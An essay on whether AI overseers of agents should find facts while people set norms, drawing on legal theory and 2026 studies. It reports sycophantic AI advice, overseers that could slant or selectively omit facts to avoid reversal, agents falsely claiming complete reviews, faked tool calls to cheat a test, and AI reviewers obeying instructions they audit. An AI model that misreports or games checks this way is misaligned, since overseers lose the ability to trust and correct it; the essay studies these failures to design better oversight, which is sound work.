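When there is no answer key, researchers often ask people to rate moral advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants they might win £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

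Participants rated the AI as considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. They also found it more sycophantic, and the transcripts supported this, with 87% of the AI advisers endorsing what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% of the humans. The advice had no clear effect on donations, which averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance.

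When the researchers put the same choice to the model directly, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 tries. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. So a human reviewer who talks through a difficult norm with an AI may get back a version of their own opinion and trust it more because it came from a machine, which makes high ratings weak evidence that the advice was good.

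*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares human and AI choices between transplant patients, notes that people found AI moral advice more balanced or empathetic in several studies but remained reluctant to delegate moral authority to machines.

### Consent and accountability

That reluctance could be prejudice, but it may also reflect a sensible view about who has the right to decide. Voters can influence human judges, at least indirectly, through elections and appointments. Posner and Saran doubt that voters or political elites would accept the judgment of a machine they could not influence this way. Even for a case so close that either result would be defensible, Posner said in the lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

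A coin flip needs no skill, so this argument is purely about legitimacy. On this view, someone must answer for the decision, and others must be able to criticize, overrule or remove that person. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object on related grounds to judges asking a language model for the "ordinary meaning" of a law. The model predicts how large numbers of people would interpret the words, biases included, and that prediction replaces the judge's decision about what the law is. Pruss and Allen consider this politically illegitimate because it cuts short human discretion.

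These arguments apply better to courts than to companies. The forty people who lost work in the restart didn't elect the company's human reviewer and probably can't remove that person. Replacing an AI overseer with the reviewer would give them somebody to blame but not much control. They would gain more from a say in the restart policy and a way to challenge a verdict, whether a human or an AI reached it.

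The argument from consent can also support an AI's verdicts. It would do so if the users of a server knowingly agreed to let an AI overseer settle disputes under rules they had approved, and could later withdraw their agreement. The argument still requires humans to decide whether to delegate, but they might make that decision only once.

### The demand for genuine reasons

A person who loses a case may reasonably want to know why. Critics of machine judges demand what *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) calls an "aligned explanation", one whose stated reasons actually produced the decision. Modern AI seems unable to guarantee this, which would be a strong reason to keep human judges.

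Cox argues that human judges can't meet the demand either, even when they are honest, unbiased and fully aware of their own thinking. The cause is normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains once all the facts are known. A judge who handles this uncertainty rationally will often reach a decision for reasons that the written opinion leaves out.

Suppose a reviewer must rule on whether agents owe other users a warning before every restart. The reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that they do, and that wrongly excusing agents from this duty would be five times as bad as wrongly imposing it. Imposing the duty has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and not imposing it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2. The reviewer should therefore impose it, despite thinking that agents probably don't owe a warning. In the written ruling, the reviewer would normally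 argue that they do. Those arguments might be good, but the reviewer based the decision on the odds and the stakes.

A reviewer could write down the odds instead, which might be wise in AI oversight. Experiments give a more ordinary reason to doubt human explanations. In the war-crimes case, sympathy apparently influenced the judges, but none of the 31 mentioned it. Demanding genuine reasons therefore favors humans less than it first appears to, though it may still be a useful check on an overseer's findings.

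Cox also rejects a common reply from defenders of machine judges, that nobody has a right to a human decision, only to a better one. The reply assumes that the people who build the machine know what "better" means. If they don't, they can't just pick an objective and build it in. For example, an overseer's designers might pick a theory on which warnings make no moral difference, although they know that a rival theory treats them as a duty. An overseer built on the chosen theory alone might excuse agents from warning anyone, even when a warning would have no downside. Requiring the warning would be better on the rival theory and no worse on the chosen one. A fixed objective also doesn't account for how much is at stake if it is wrong.

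This criticism applies most directly to systems with a single built-in goal. Someone can ask a language model to weigh two theories against each other. But Katz and Zamir's results suggest that a model told to follow one consideration tends to drop the other, so its designers would have to explicitly ask it to weigh both.

### Delegating as a legislature does

Legislatures have long delegated normative work to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo's 2025 paper draws lessons from how American law controls such delegation. When Congress gives an agency power, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and on "major questions" it must be extremely explicit about what it is delegating.

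For AI, Caputo suggests that humans might keep designing the rules for autonomous military AI and the critical risk thresholds, which mark how much danger is too much. Alternatively, AI could design them under close human instruction and oversight. Less critical thresholds might be delegated to AI. For example, an AI could work out when a new model's capabilities require a full safety evaluation, if people gave it clear guidance and an accountable person accepted or rejected the result. It could also decide where to send a limited number of safety testers, with human approval for any large shift.

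Caputo would add procedures that agencies already follow. People affected by a rule should be able to comment before it takes effect, and the AI should have to address their comments. The AI should also give its true reasons rather than invent plausible ones afterwards. Caputo is more hopeful than Cox that AI can meet this demand, because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings and written reasoning, and may eventually get a firmer guarantee than any human agency provides.

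This approach lets an AI make some norms, which the split between facts and norms does not allow. Someone must also decide which questions are major. How long an agent must wait before a restart sounds like a minor question, but it becomes a major one if hospitals run on the servers. Congress can take back a power that it delegated too casually, and a company would need to be able to do the same with its overseer's powers.

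### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger delegation of authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favored handing decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake.

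Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic, but a spokesperson for the company replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

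Amodei's main complaint was that the Axios report had confused governing society with completing a task. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thought greater autonomy was clearly desirable in many such cases, though he would slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI without enough supervision. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with that criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

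The distinction makes Amodei's remarks easier to reconcile, since people can let a machine drive a car without letting it write the traffic laws. But it doesn't match the distinction between facts and norms. A self-driving car applies norms whenever it decides how much room to leave a cyclist, so anyone who lets it drive has delegated some normative work.

It is difficult to say whether an AI overseer is performing tasks or governing people. Each check of a restart is a task, but if developers learn from its verdicts that six minutes' warning is enough, the overseer has begun to govern them.

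### What each argument reserves for humans

None of these arguments reserves all normative work for humans.

| Argument | Making norms | Interpreting them | Applying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans judge better | Unproven | Unproven | When a rule gives a bad result |
| People must consent | Yes, or the choice to delegate | When a reading creates a new duty | No |
| Someone must be accountable | Yes | Yes | On appeal |
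| Law needs human discretion (Pruss and Allen) | Not addressed | Yes | Not addressed |
| Decisions need genuine reasons | No, if Cox is right | No, if Cox is right | No, if Cox is right |
| Delegation needs limits (Caputo) | Major norms and guiding principles | Not settled | No, but with checks |
| AI must not govern society (Amodei) | Yes, for society's rules | Not settled | No, within a task |

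Premise 3 is therefore strongest for making norms, where legitimacy rather than competence supports it. Interpretation deserves similar protection when it also makes norms. For example, someone who interprets "reasonable care" for the first time and concludes that it includes a ten-minute warning has in effect made a rule. The people bound by that rule have the same claim to a say as if the company had written it into the policy.

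The case for having humans apply every norm is much weaker. GPT-5's record in the car case suggests that a good overseer could apply clear rules at least as consistently as people, and most of the arguments from legitimacy are compatible with that. They do require that people affected by a verdict can appeal to a person with the power to overturn it. The forty users might argue on appeal that six minutes' warning was too short, or that there was no warning at all. The person hearing the appeal can decide for themselves whether six minutes was fair, but would probably have to start from the overseer's report to decide whether a warning appeared.

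## How control of the facts can decide the outcome

A person who hears an appeal about the restart can decide afresh what reasonable care requires, but usually learns what happened from the AI overseer. Premise 5 is that whoever decides the norms controls the outcome. The overseer can defeat that control with a false report, or even with a report in which every sentence is true.

### Winning on the facts

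Jerome Frank, an American appeal judge, thought lawyers paid too little attention to how trial judges find facts. In *Say It with Music*, Frank (1948) wrote the textbook view of judging as R × F = D, where a rule applied to the facts gives the decision. But F depends on the judge. Suppose one witness swears that Brash hit Angry on a Thursday, and two others swear they were with Brash all day and saw no such thing. A judge may believe the one witness, and no appeal court can call that a mistake.

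As a young lawyer, Frank represented a woman in a week-long trial without a jury. The judge ruled for the plaintiff on every doubtful point of evidence, then decided the case for Frank's client. A year later, the judge explained that the woman was hard-working and stood to lose all her property to the plaintiff, who had plenty of money, under a rule the judge considered legally right but very unjust. "So I decided to lick him on the facts," he told Frank. This let him decide against the plaintiff without changing the rule, and his rulings on evidence had given the plaintiff nothing to appeal.

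Frank doubted that many judges did this deliberately, and thought it was usually unconscious or only half conscious.

*Garratt v. Dailey*, a case from Washington State in the 1950s, may be an example. Five-year-old Brian Dailey moved a garden chair, and Ruth Garratt fell when she tried to sit where it had been. The trial judge accepted Brian's story that he had taken the chair to sit on it himself, then noticed Garratt and tried to push it back under her. The judge ruled for Brian because he had meant no harm. An appeal court ruled that Brian would be liable if he had known she was about to sit down, even if he meant no harm. The trial judge reviewed the evidence again, heard more argument, and found that Brian had known this when he moved the chair.

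One innocent explanation is that the appeal court had asked the judge to look specifically at what the boy knew. But the two findings conflict about when he knew it, and each made the case easy to decide under the rule the judge was applying at the time.

### A simple model of fact discretion

In *Judicial Fact Discretion*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2008) use *Garratt* to introduce a mathematical model of this behavior. They take the term "fact discretion" from Frank's book *Courts on Trial*, which called the power "almost boundless".

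In the model, one person has injured another. The true harm is *h*, and the law is clear that damages must equal the harm. The judge learns *h* but can announce a different figure, *h′*, and must then award exactly *h′*. The judge would prefer to award *d\**, perhaps out of sympathy for one side. Missing that preferred award bothers the judge, and so does departing from the evidence. The judge's total loss is

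½(*h′* − *d\**)² + ½*c*(*h′* − *h*)²

Here *c* measures how costly it is to bend the facts. It is low when the evidence is complicated or the witnesses disagree. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero:

(*h′* − *d\**) + *c*(*h′* − *h*) = 0

Solving for *h′* gives

*h′* = (*d\** + *ch*) / (1 + *c*)

The finding is therefore a weighted average of the truth and the result the judge wants. If the true harm is $40,000 and the judge wants to award $80,000, the judge finds harm of $60,000 when *c* = 1 and $50,000 when *c* = 3. If bending the facts had no downside for the judge, the finding would be the full $80,000.

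If the losing side appeals, the appeal court accepts the finding and checks only whether the judge applied the law correctly. The law requires the award to match the finding, and both are $60,000, so the court finds no error. In the model, appeals make no difference when the law is settled.

Unsettled law can lead even a fair judge to distort the facts. Suppose nobody has decided whether damages should cover mental suffering. A judge who finds that the victim suffered must rule on that question, and an appeal court that leans the other way may reverse the ruling. The judge can avoid that risk by finding no suffering. If judges dislike reversal enough, and enough appeal courts are biased, fair judges will also distort the facts toward whichever precedent is safe from reversal. Fair judges report the truth if every appeal court is unbiased.

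Some evidence suggests that real judges do this. Gennaioli and Shleifer cite a 2007 study by Schanzenbach and Tiller of federal sentencing, where guidelines limited judges' choices. For street crimes, Democratic appointees still gave shorter sentences than Republican ones, apparently by adjusting findings of fact that appeal courts seldom questioned.

An AI overseer could behave like this without having a judge's sympathies. If its makers trained it partly on how rarely human reviewers overturn its reports, they would be rewarding findings that leave a reviewer nothing to question. Suppose company policy clearly covers agents that warn all users and agents that warn none, but not agents that warn only some. The overseer might then learn to describe a warning that reached half the users as "no effective warning".

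### Two true accounts of the restart

The judge in Frank's story had to claim to believe something. An overseer that summarizes two hundred thousand lines of logs needn't go that far, because it has to leave almost everything out anyway. Here are two summaries that it could write from the same log:

> The server's disk was 98% full and still filling. The agent tried and failed to free some space, so it restarted the server to prevent a crash. All services were running again within a minute. The restart interrupted forty sessions.

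> The agent's terminal received a notice that forty people were logged in. Forty seconds later, the agent restarted the server without warning them, though it could have done so with one command. All forty lost work.

Both accounts are accurate, but a reader would probably excuse the agent after seeing only the one that mentions the disk, and blame it after seeing only the one that mentions the notice.

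**Choosing which facts to report** does most of the work here. Neither summary contains the other's most important fact.

**Choosing how to describe the facts** can also decide the outcome. "Interrupted forty sessions" and "all forty lost work" describe the same event. A description can be true but useless for its purpose. The Regulatory Review reports that an Arkansas algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems".

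Details may influence a reviewer just by standing out. *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2015) models judges who attend most to whatever is striking in a comparison, so legally irrelevant information can change their decisions. The model accounts for several experimental findings, including anchoring, in which damages awards shift toward an arbitrary number. A report that opens with "98% full" might have a similar effect, even if the disk had been that full for a month.

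**Deciding when to stop investigating** is the hardest of these choices to detect, because the report can accurately list everything the overseer read. Suppose five pieces of evidence exist, and each is equally likely to favor the agent or count against it. An overseer that always examines all five has a 1/2 chance of finding that most of them favor the agent. Another overseer stops as soon as it has more evidence for the agent than against it. It has a 1/2 chance of stopping after one piece, 1/8 after three and 1/16 after five, so it favors the agent about 69% of the time.

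Current AI agents often stop early without saying so, even when they have no reason to favor either side. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready to ship, and compared each agent's report with the record of what it had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, there was at least one file from which the agent had read no distinctive line.

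In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed that its review was complete. In another 27.5%, it said nothing false about its coverage but didn't disclose the gap. Grok-4.6 rarely made the false claim, but it left the gap undisclosed in 66% of its incomplete runs. Agents that didn't disclose a gap missed 42% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file.

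The researchers deliberately made their five tasks demanding, and the agents were reviewing documents and code rather than another agent's conduct, so the rates for AI overseers could be quite different. Still, nobody had pressured these agents to hide anything, so an agent can produce a selective record without having a motive to do so.

### Why fresh review of the norm is not enough

Suppose a human reviewer receives only the account with the disk. The review is de novo, so the reviewer decides every normative question from scratch, and concludes that an agent that knows about other users must always warn them. The reviewer still clears the agent, because nothing in the report shows that it knew about other users. De novo review lets the reviewer replace the overseer's view of the norm, but it doesn't supply facts that are missing from the report.

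A reviewer can ask for more information, and a clear rule makes it obvious what to ask for. If the policy requires agents to warn users before a restart, a report that never mentions a warning is clearly incomplete. A standard like "reasonable care" gives much less guidance about what might be missing. The forty users could fill some gaps, since they know what they lost and whether a warning appeared on their screens, but they can't know what was on the agent's terminal.

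Premise 5 is therefore false as it stands. People who decide the norms control the outcome only to the extent that they can also find out the facts their norms make relevant.

### Do people see through a slanted report?

Most of the evidence suggests that people are not naturally suspicious of what machines tell them. If they were, they could perhaps keep control. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that researchers had documented it in aviation and elsewhere long before language models existed.

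Some earlier research concerned risk assessments, in which an algorithm estimates, for example, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen as evidence that people can be biased in when they follow or depart from such advice. A human checker may therefore add a new bias to the algorithm's errors. The study is now mainly of historical interest because a risk score is a single number, while an AI overseer can supply a whole story with its conclusion.

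In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed the available checks. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

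A selective report, like a silent defect, doesn't look broken. In earlier interviews by the same team, one user of coding agents admitted to not following much of what an agent did "unless it is not working".

These are small studies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also warns that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so they may not show how people oversee AI in their own jobs. An engineer who will have to repair the server may read a report more carefully than a volunteer would, or less carefully after reading hundreds of earlier reports that turned out to be fine.

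Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the problem partly by requiring providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this is enough. The duty falls on the company that provides the system, although some causes of the bias lie in the workplace that uses it. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that a decision was biased often requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Awareness alone is probably a weak remedy, since the DeepMind raters over-relied on the AI despite repeated warnings that it could mislead them.

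### The trap of adding a human

Crootof and colleagues warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", a common way of designing such arrangements. A designer notices something an algorithm does badly, adds a human who is supposed to do it well, and assumes that the combination will have the strengths of both. The name comes from engineers' term for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", such as the one the psychologist Paul Fitts made for air traffic control in 1951.

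It may instead have the weaknesses of both, since people who only watch a machine lose vigilance and skill.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows what can happen when people have to rely on a machine for the facts. An instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water still covered the reactor core. Working from this information, staff took steps that at first looked like human error. Those steps uncovered the core, and part of it melted.

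"Facts for the machine, norms for people" closely resembles an entry on a MABA-MABA list. It gives people the work that machines supposedly do badly, but makes them depend on machines for all the facts they need to do it.

The warning is weaker if humans decide norms because they have a right to, rather than because they are better at it. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for including a human, and several, such as protecting the dignity of the people affected or making someone accountable, have little to do with accuracy. But a company should then say which reason it has. A reviewer who is there to catch the overseer's mistakes needs the time, training and evidence to do so, and someone else has to catch them if the reviewer is there only to take responsibility.

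Crootof and colleagues would regulate the human and the machine as a single system. In the terms of Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, regulation should aim to raise *c*, the cost of bending the facts.

### Demanding reasons

In "hard look" review, American courts require an agency to give reasons that take account of the whole record. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had dropped a rule that required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that manufacturers would mostly choose belts that people could easily detach, so the rule might do little good. The Supreme Court rejected the decision, partly because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags.

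Under this approach, an agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or "entirely fail to consider an important aspect" of a problem. Caputo suggests holding AI that makes rules to the same standard, and a human reviewer could apply it to an overseer. The account with the disk would fail because it doesn't address what the agent knew about other users.

This would catch many careless reports, but it works less well when only the overseer knows what is missing. Everyone involved in *State Farm* knew about airbags, because the agency's own rule had allowed them, and an insurance company had good reason to bring them up. In contrast, only someone who has read the log would know about the notice.

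Hard look review also assumes that the stated reasons for a decision influenced it, but an AI's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Frank had the same doubt about judges, whose published findings show only what they say they thought. According to The Regulatory Review, courts deal with this by policing the procedures that officials follow. It argues that this may not work for AI, because oaths, whistleblower protections and the public's right to demand documents also keep officials honest.

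An AI overseer does have one advantage over a judge. A company can record every file the overseer opens, whereas no one may cross-examine a judge about which exhibits the judge read. Smyth and colleagues showed that a report was misleading without knowing what their agents were thinking, and a reviewer could likewise check whether the overseer opened the disk records without knowing why it left them out. The company would have to store the log where the overseer can't alter it. In a recent incident cited by Smyth and colleagues, agents were trying to cheat on a test, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

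### Going back to the evidence

Giving reviewers the raw evidence is an obvious remedy for a selective summary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its output and need to supervise it while it works. Seeing the original material can change a reviewer's mind, as it did when Justice Breyer watched the video of the police chase.

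But people don't always use the evidence well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. People shown a long list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, still missed small errors with large effects. Displays that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also give people a reason to trust the agent too much. A reviewer who sees forty orderly steps may conclude that the investigation was thorough even when the step that mattered is missing.

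Who selects the evidence also matters. If the overseer attaches only the ten log entries that support its summary, the reviewer gets the same slant in a more convincing form. The reviewer needs to be able to search the full log, and it would help if they started with a question the overseer didn't write, such as "What did the agent see in the five minutes before the restart?"

### A second investigator

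A company could ask another AI to check the overseer's report, but such checks are much better at catching false statements than omissions.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges on notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except that one either added or altered a fact, or left out a fact that the transcript established. Random guessing would score the flawed note lower half the time. Across eight designs, the judges did so 79 to 94% of the time for additions and alterations, but only 50 to 63% of the time for omissions. Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote didn't make the judges usable for finding omissions.

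Changing the task helped more. The AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best version of this method still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. Listing all the facts in a server log would be harder, because a log is much longer than a consultation transcript.

The other AI should therefore investigate from the log before it sees the overseer's report, and only then compare the two. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) gives another reason for this order. It tested three AI agents as reviewers of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave. The agents raised only 1.3 to 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, and in several cases they obeyed the instructions they were supposed to be auditing. The low score may not carry over to reconstructing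 a restart, which depends less on opinion than judging instructions does, but a reviewer's risk of being influenced by what it reviews probably applies there too.

Another option is to have two overseers argue opposite sides, as lawyers do. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, each side moves toward the truth if the law is settled and the judge is unbiased and finds it worthwhile to check the facts. This is because the judge will penalize whoever strays further from the truth. If the law is unsettled, even an unbiased judge may prefer not to check, and both sides do best by exaggerating. Two arguing overseers would therefore probably be most useful under a clear policy, with a reviewer who is prepared to open the log.

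### Random audits and simpler rules

In a random audit, people use the original evidence to reinvestigate a few incidents, whatever the overseer reported. The overseer must not influence which ones they choose. Otherwise, a report that made a serious incident sound routine would also keep it out of the audit.

A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread slant. Suppose 2% of an overseer's 10,000 monthly reports are seriously misleading, and people audit 100 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one misleading report is

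1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

Auditors can also miss misleading reports. If they recognize only one in three, their chance of catching at least one falls to 49%, and they would need about 300 audits to get back to 87%. Audits are much worse at catching a single important misleading report, since each report has only a 1% chance of being audited. A company should therefore audit a larger share of the incidents that did the most harm.

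An audit can deter a judge who dislikes being reversed, but it changes an AI overseer only if the developers act on the results, for example by retraining it. Gennaioli and Shleifer's model also gives a reason to be careful with that retraining, because if the auditors have biases of their own, training the overseer to satisfy them would teach it to report whatever facts they find easiest to accept.

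People can also protect their control by writing norms that depend on only a few facts. Gennaioli and Shleifer suggest that when fact-finders have extreme discretion over the facts, clear rules based on easily verified facts may work better than case-by-case judgment. For example, a ten-minute warning rule leaves an overseer little room to slant its report, because anyone can compare two times in the log. But if a company wants to excuse an agent for skipping the warning to save a failing disk, it has to consider more facts, which makes it more dependent on whoever reports them.

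## Divisions of labor already in use: benefits, arbitration, courts and baseball

Some institutions have already handed part of a decision to a machine, often after making their rules definite enough for a machine to follow. The three below are only analogies for leaving facts to the machine and norms to people, because in each one the machine makes some normative judgments or people still find the facts.

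| Institution | Who finds the facts | Who applies the standard | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disability benefits | A human judge | The same judge | Software flags possible errors, and people decide what to do |
| AI-led arbitration | AI, in a draft | AI, in the same draft | A human arbitrator |
| Major League Baseball, 2026 | An umpire | The same umpire | Cameras and software, if a player objects |

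### Software that checks the judge

The Social Security Administration pays disability benefits to Americans who can't work because of a lasting medical condition. State officials decide each claim first. An applicant who loses can ask them to reconsider, then ask one of about 1,500 administrative law judges for a new decision, then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and finally to a federal court.

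*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes software called Insight, which checks draft decisions for about 30 kinds of quality problem. It extracts the findings and reasons from the draft, adds the applicant's information from the agency's case system, and applies fixed rules and statistical models. If a draft cites a regulation that depends on age, Insight can check the citation against the applicant's date of birth. It doesn't decide any part of the claim or recommend a correction, and staff see an on-screen reminder that an alert is only a starting point.

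This is nearly the reverse of the split. A person hears the applicant, decides what the medical evidence shows and applies the definition of disability, and then the machine checks the result. Insight's record therefore can't show whether AI finds facts as well as people do (premise 2).

It bears more on premise 4, that a reviewer can catch wrong findings. The agency's appeals office found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Staff had adopted shortcuts that skipped parts of the required analysis but usually led to an acceptable result. Software can detect a skipped step without redoing the case. It is much less likely to detect that a judge disbelieved an honest applicant, because a draft with this mistake can be complete and consistent.

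There is little evidence about Insight's effects. The agency gave it to some appeals staff for voluntary use in early 2017, to all of them late that year and to the hearing offices in late 2018. The agency's internal studies linked the software to better drafts and more efficient work, and most of the early users it surveyed found the alerts accurate. But Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that there has been limited formal evaluation of how Insight affects accuracy and how often reviewers send cases back.

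In their account, the appeals office completed 94 cases per staff member in the 2009 fiscal year, 146 by 2013 and 161 in 2017. Most of the increase came before the Insight software, when managers set productivity targets and cut training from 18 months to five.

The agency also had to make its rules more definite before software could check them. Judges must answer five questions in a fixed order, and staff mapped the possible answers onto a decision tree with about 2,000 kinds of outcome. For many applicants, guidelines called the Grid Rules then determine the conclusion from four main factors: age, education, work experience and "residual functional capacity" (what the person can still do despite the condition).

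Residual functional capacity is by far the most debatable of the four. Once a judge has decided it, the grid may leave nothing else to decide, so that finding can settle the claim even though other people wrote the grid. This casts doubt on premise 5, that whoever decides the norms controls the outcome. In disability cases, at least, a judge makes the decisive finding, and the applicant can address that judge in a hearing.

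The appeals office was more cautious with a model that predicted who would win. It used the predictions to move likely winners up the queue but hid the predictions from the people deciding the cases, to avoid prejudicing the outcome. The model picked out about 10% of cases as likely awards, when only 2.5 to 3% normally ended in a fully favorable decision. That error does little harm when it only affects the order of cases, but some staff might have relied on the predictions if they had seen them.

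### How much influence is too much?

Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, rank nine uses of AI in benefits decisions from least to most probable influence on the outcome. Checking drafts for errors is fourth, and making a preliminary decision that a human then reviews is eighth, just below full automation. They argue that safeguards should grow with the machine's influence, because a right to opt out of every use of AI would force agencies to run two systems and slow down everyone's claim.

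The general idea is sensible, but one item looks misplaced. Summarizing documents and highlighting relevant information ranks third from the bottom, below error-checking. If error-checking misses a mistake, the judge's own work is unchanged, whereas a summary can omit the fact that would have changed the judge's mind. Summarizing probably belongs much higher unless the judge routinely opens the file.

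At the far end of the scale, Michigan's system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits falsely accused thousands of people, some of whom reported fines as high as $100,000. People had written the law on fraud, but that didn't protect those whom the system wrongly found to have broken it.

Human officials don't set a high standard either. Martin and colleagues report that nearly half of the denials in the federal food-aid program in 2022 involved an incorrect decision by a person or a failure to give proper notice. Only the incorrect decisions could be errors of fact. Still, an agency deciding whether to let AI find facts should compare it with how its own officials actually perform, including their backlog.

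### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes in November 2025, after training it on more than 1,500 past awards. Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards.

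The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes a process that begins with each side submitting its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarizes them, and the side that submitted them can correct the summary. The AI then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both sides can comment on it. Next it prepares the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit. It then analyzes those issues, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis. Finally, the AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

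The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that the AI handles both facts and law: it "analyzes evidence, applies law, and drafts a proposed award". A human then reviews the facts and the law together, which makes the arrangement closer to an appeal than to a split that leaves facts to the machine and norms to people.

The American Arbitration Association describes the AI's role in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Its web page says "only the human arbitrator decides the case", but under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision in the case". The 2025 version of the rules required the arbitrator to review, validate and finalize that decision. The 2026 version added "revising as needed", although both versions let the arbitrator approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft.

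On paper, this is de novo review, since nothing in the rules tells the arbitrator to defer to the draft. In practice there are several reasons to expect deference:

- The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.
- The arbitrator reads the AI's analysis and its conclusion before issuing anything, which is the kind of help that led the DeepMind raters to over-rely on their AI.
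- Neither side ever sees the analysis or the draft award, so nobody outside can point out a mistake in them.

The AI also selects the arbitrator who will review it, from the association's national roster. The association will replace an arbitrator if either side objects on grounds such as bias or lack of diligence, so letting the AI choose is probably less of a problem than it sounds.

The comment stage is the best part of the design. Suppose a builder claims $18,000 for extra work, and the homeowner has submitted an email refusing to pay for it. If the AI's summary leaves out the email, the homeowner will almost certainly notice, because they know their own evidence. AI judges are poor at spotting omissions, as the tests on medical notes showed. But if the summary mentions the email and the later analysis gives it no weight, the homeowner can't object, because the analysis is private. The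 design therefore gives Premise 4 some support for facts that the AI leaves out, but much less for facts that it misjudges.

The rules also limit the AI and the arbitrator to what the parties submit, and they exclude live testimony. Even a long run of good awards therefore wouldn't show whether a machine can judge a witness.

### No awards, then no figures

Little is known about the tool's results. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) found the same month that lawyers liked the idea but that many were reluctant to go first. The association has since opened the tool to commercial disputes. Its page on the tool gives neither the number of cases nor how often human arbitrators have changed the draft.

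That page advertises cases that finish 20 to 25% faster and cost 35 to 45% less, attributing such savings to "early results". But in October 2025, before the launch, the association had already attributed the same speed figure, and savings of "35% or greater", to early testing. Those figures can't have come from live awards. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes a different estimate by the association, that a case could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a cut of 40 to 50%.

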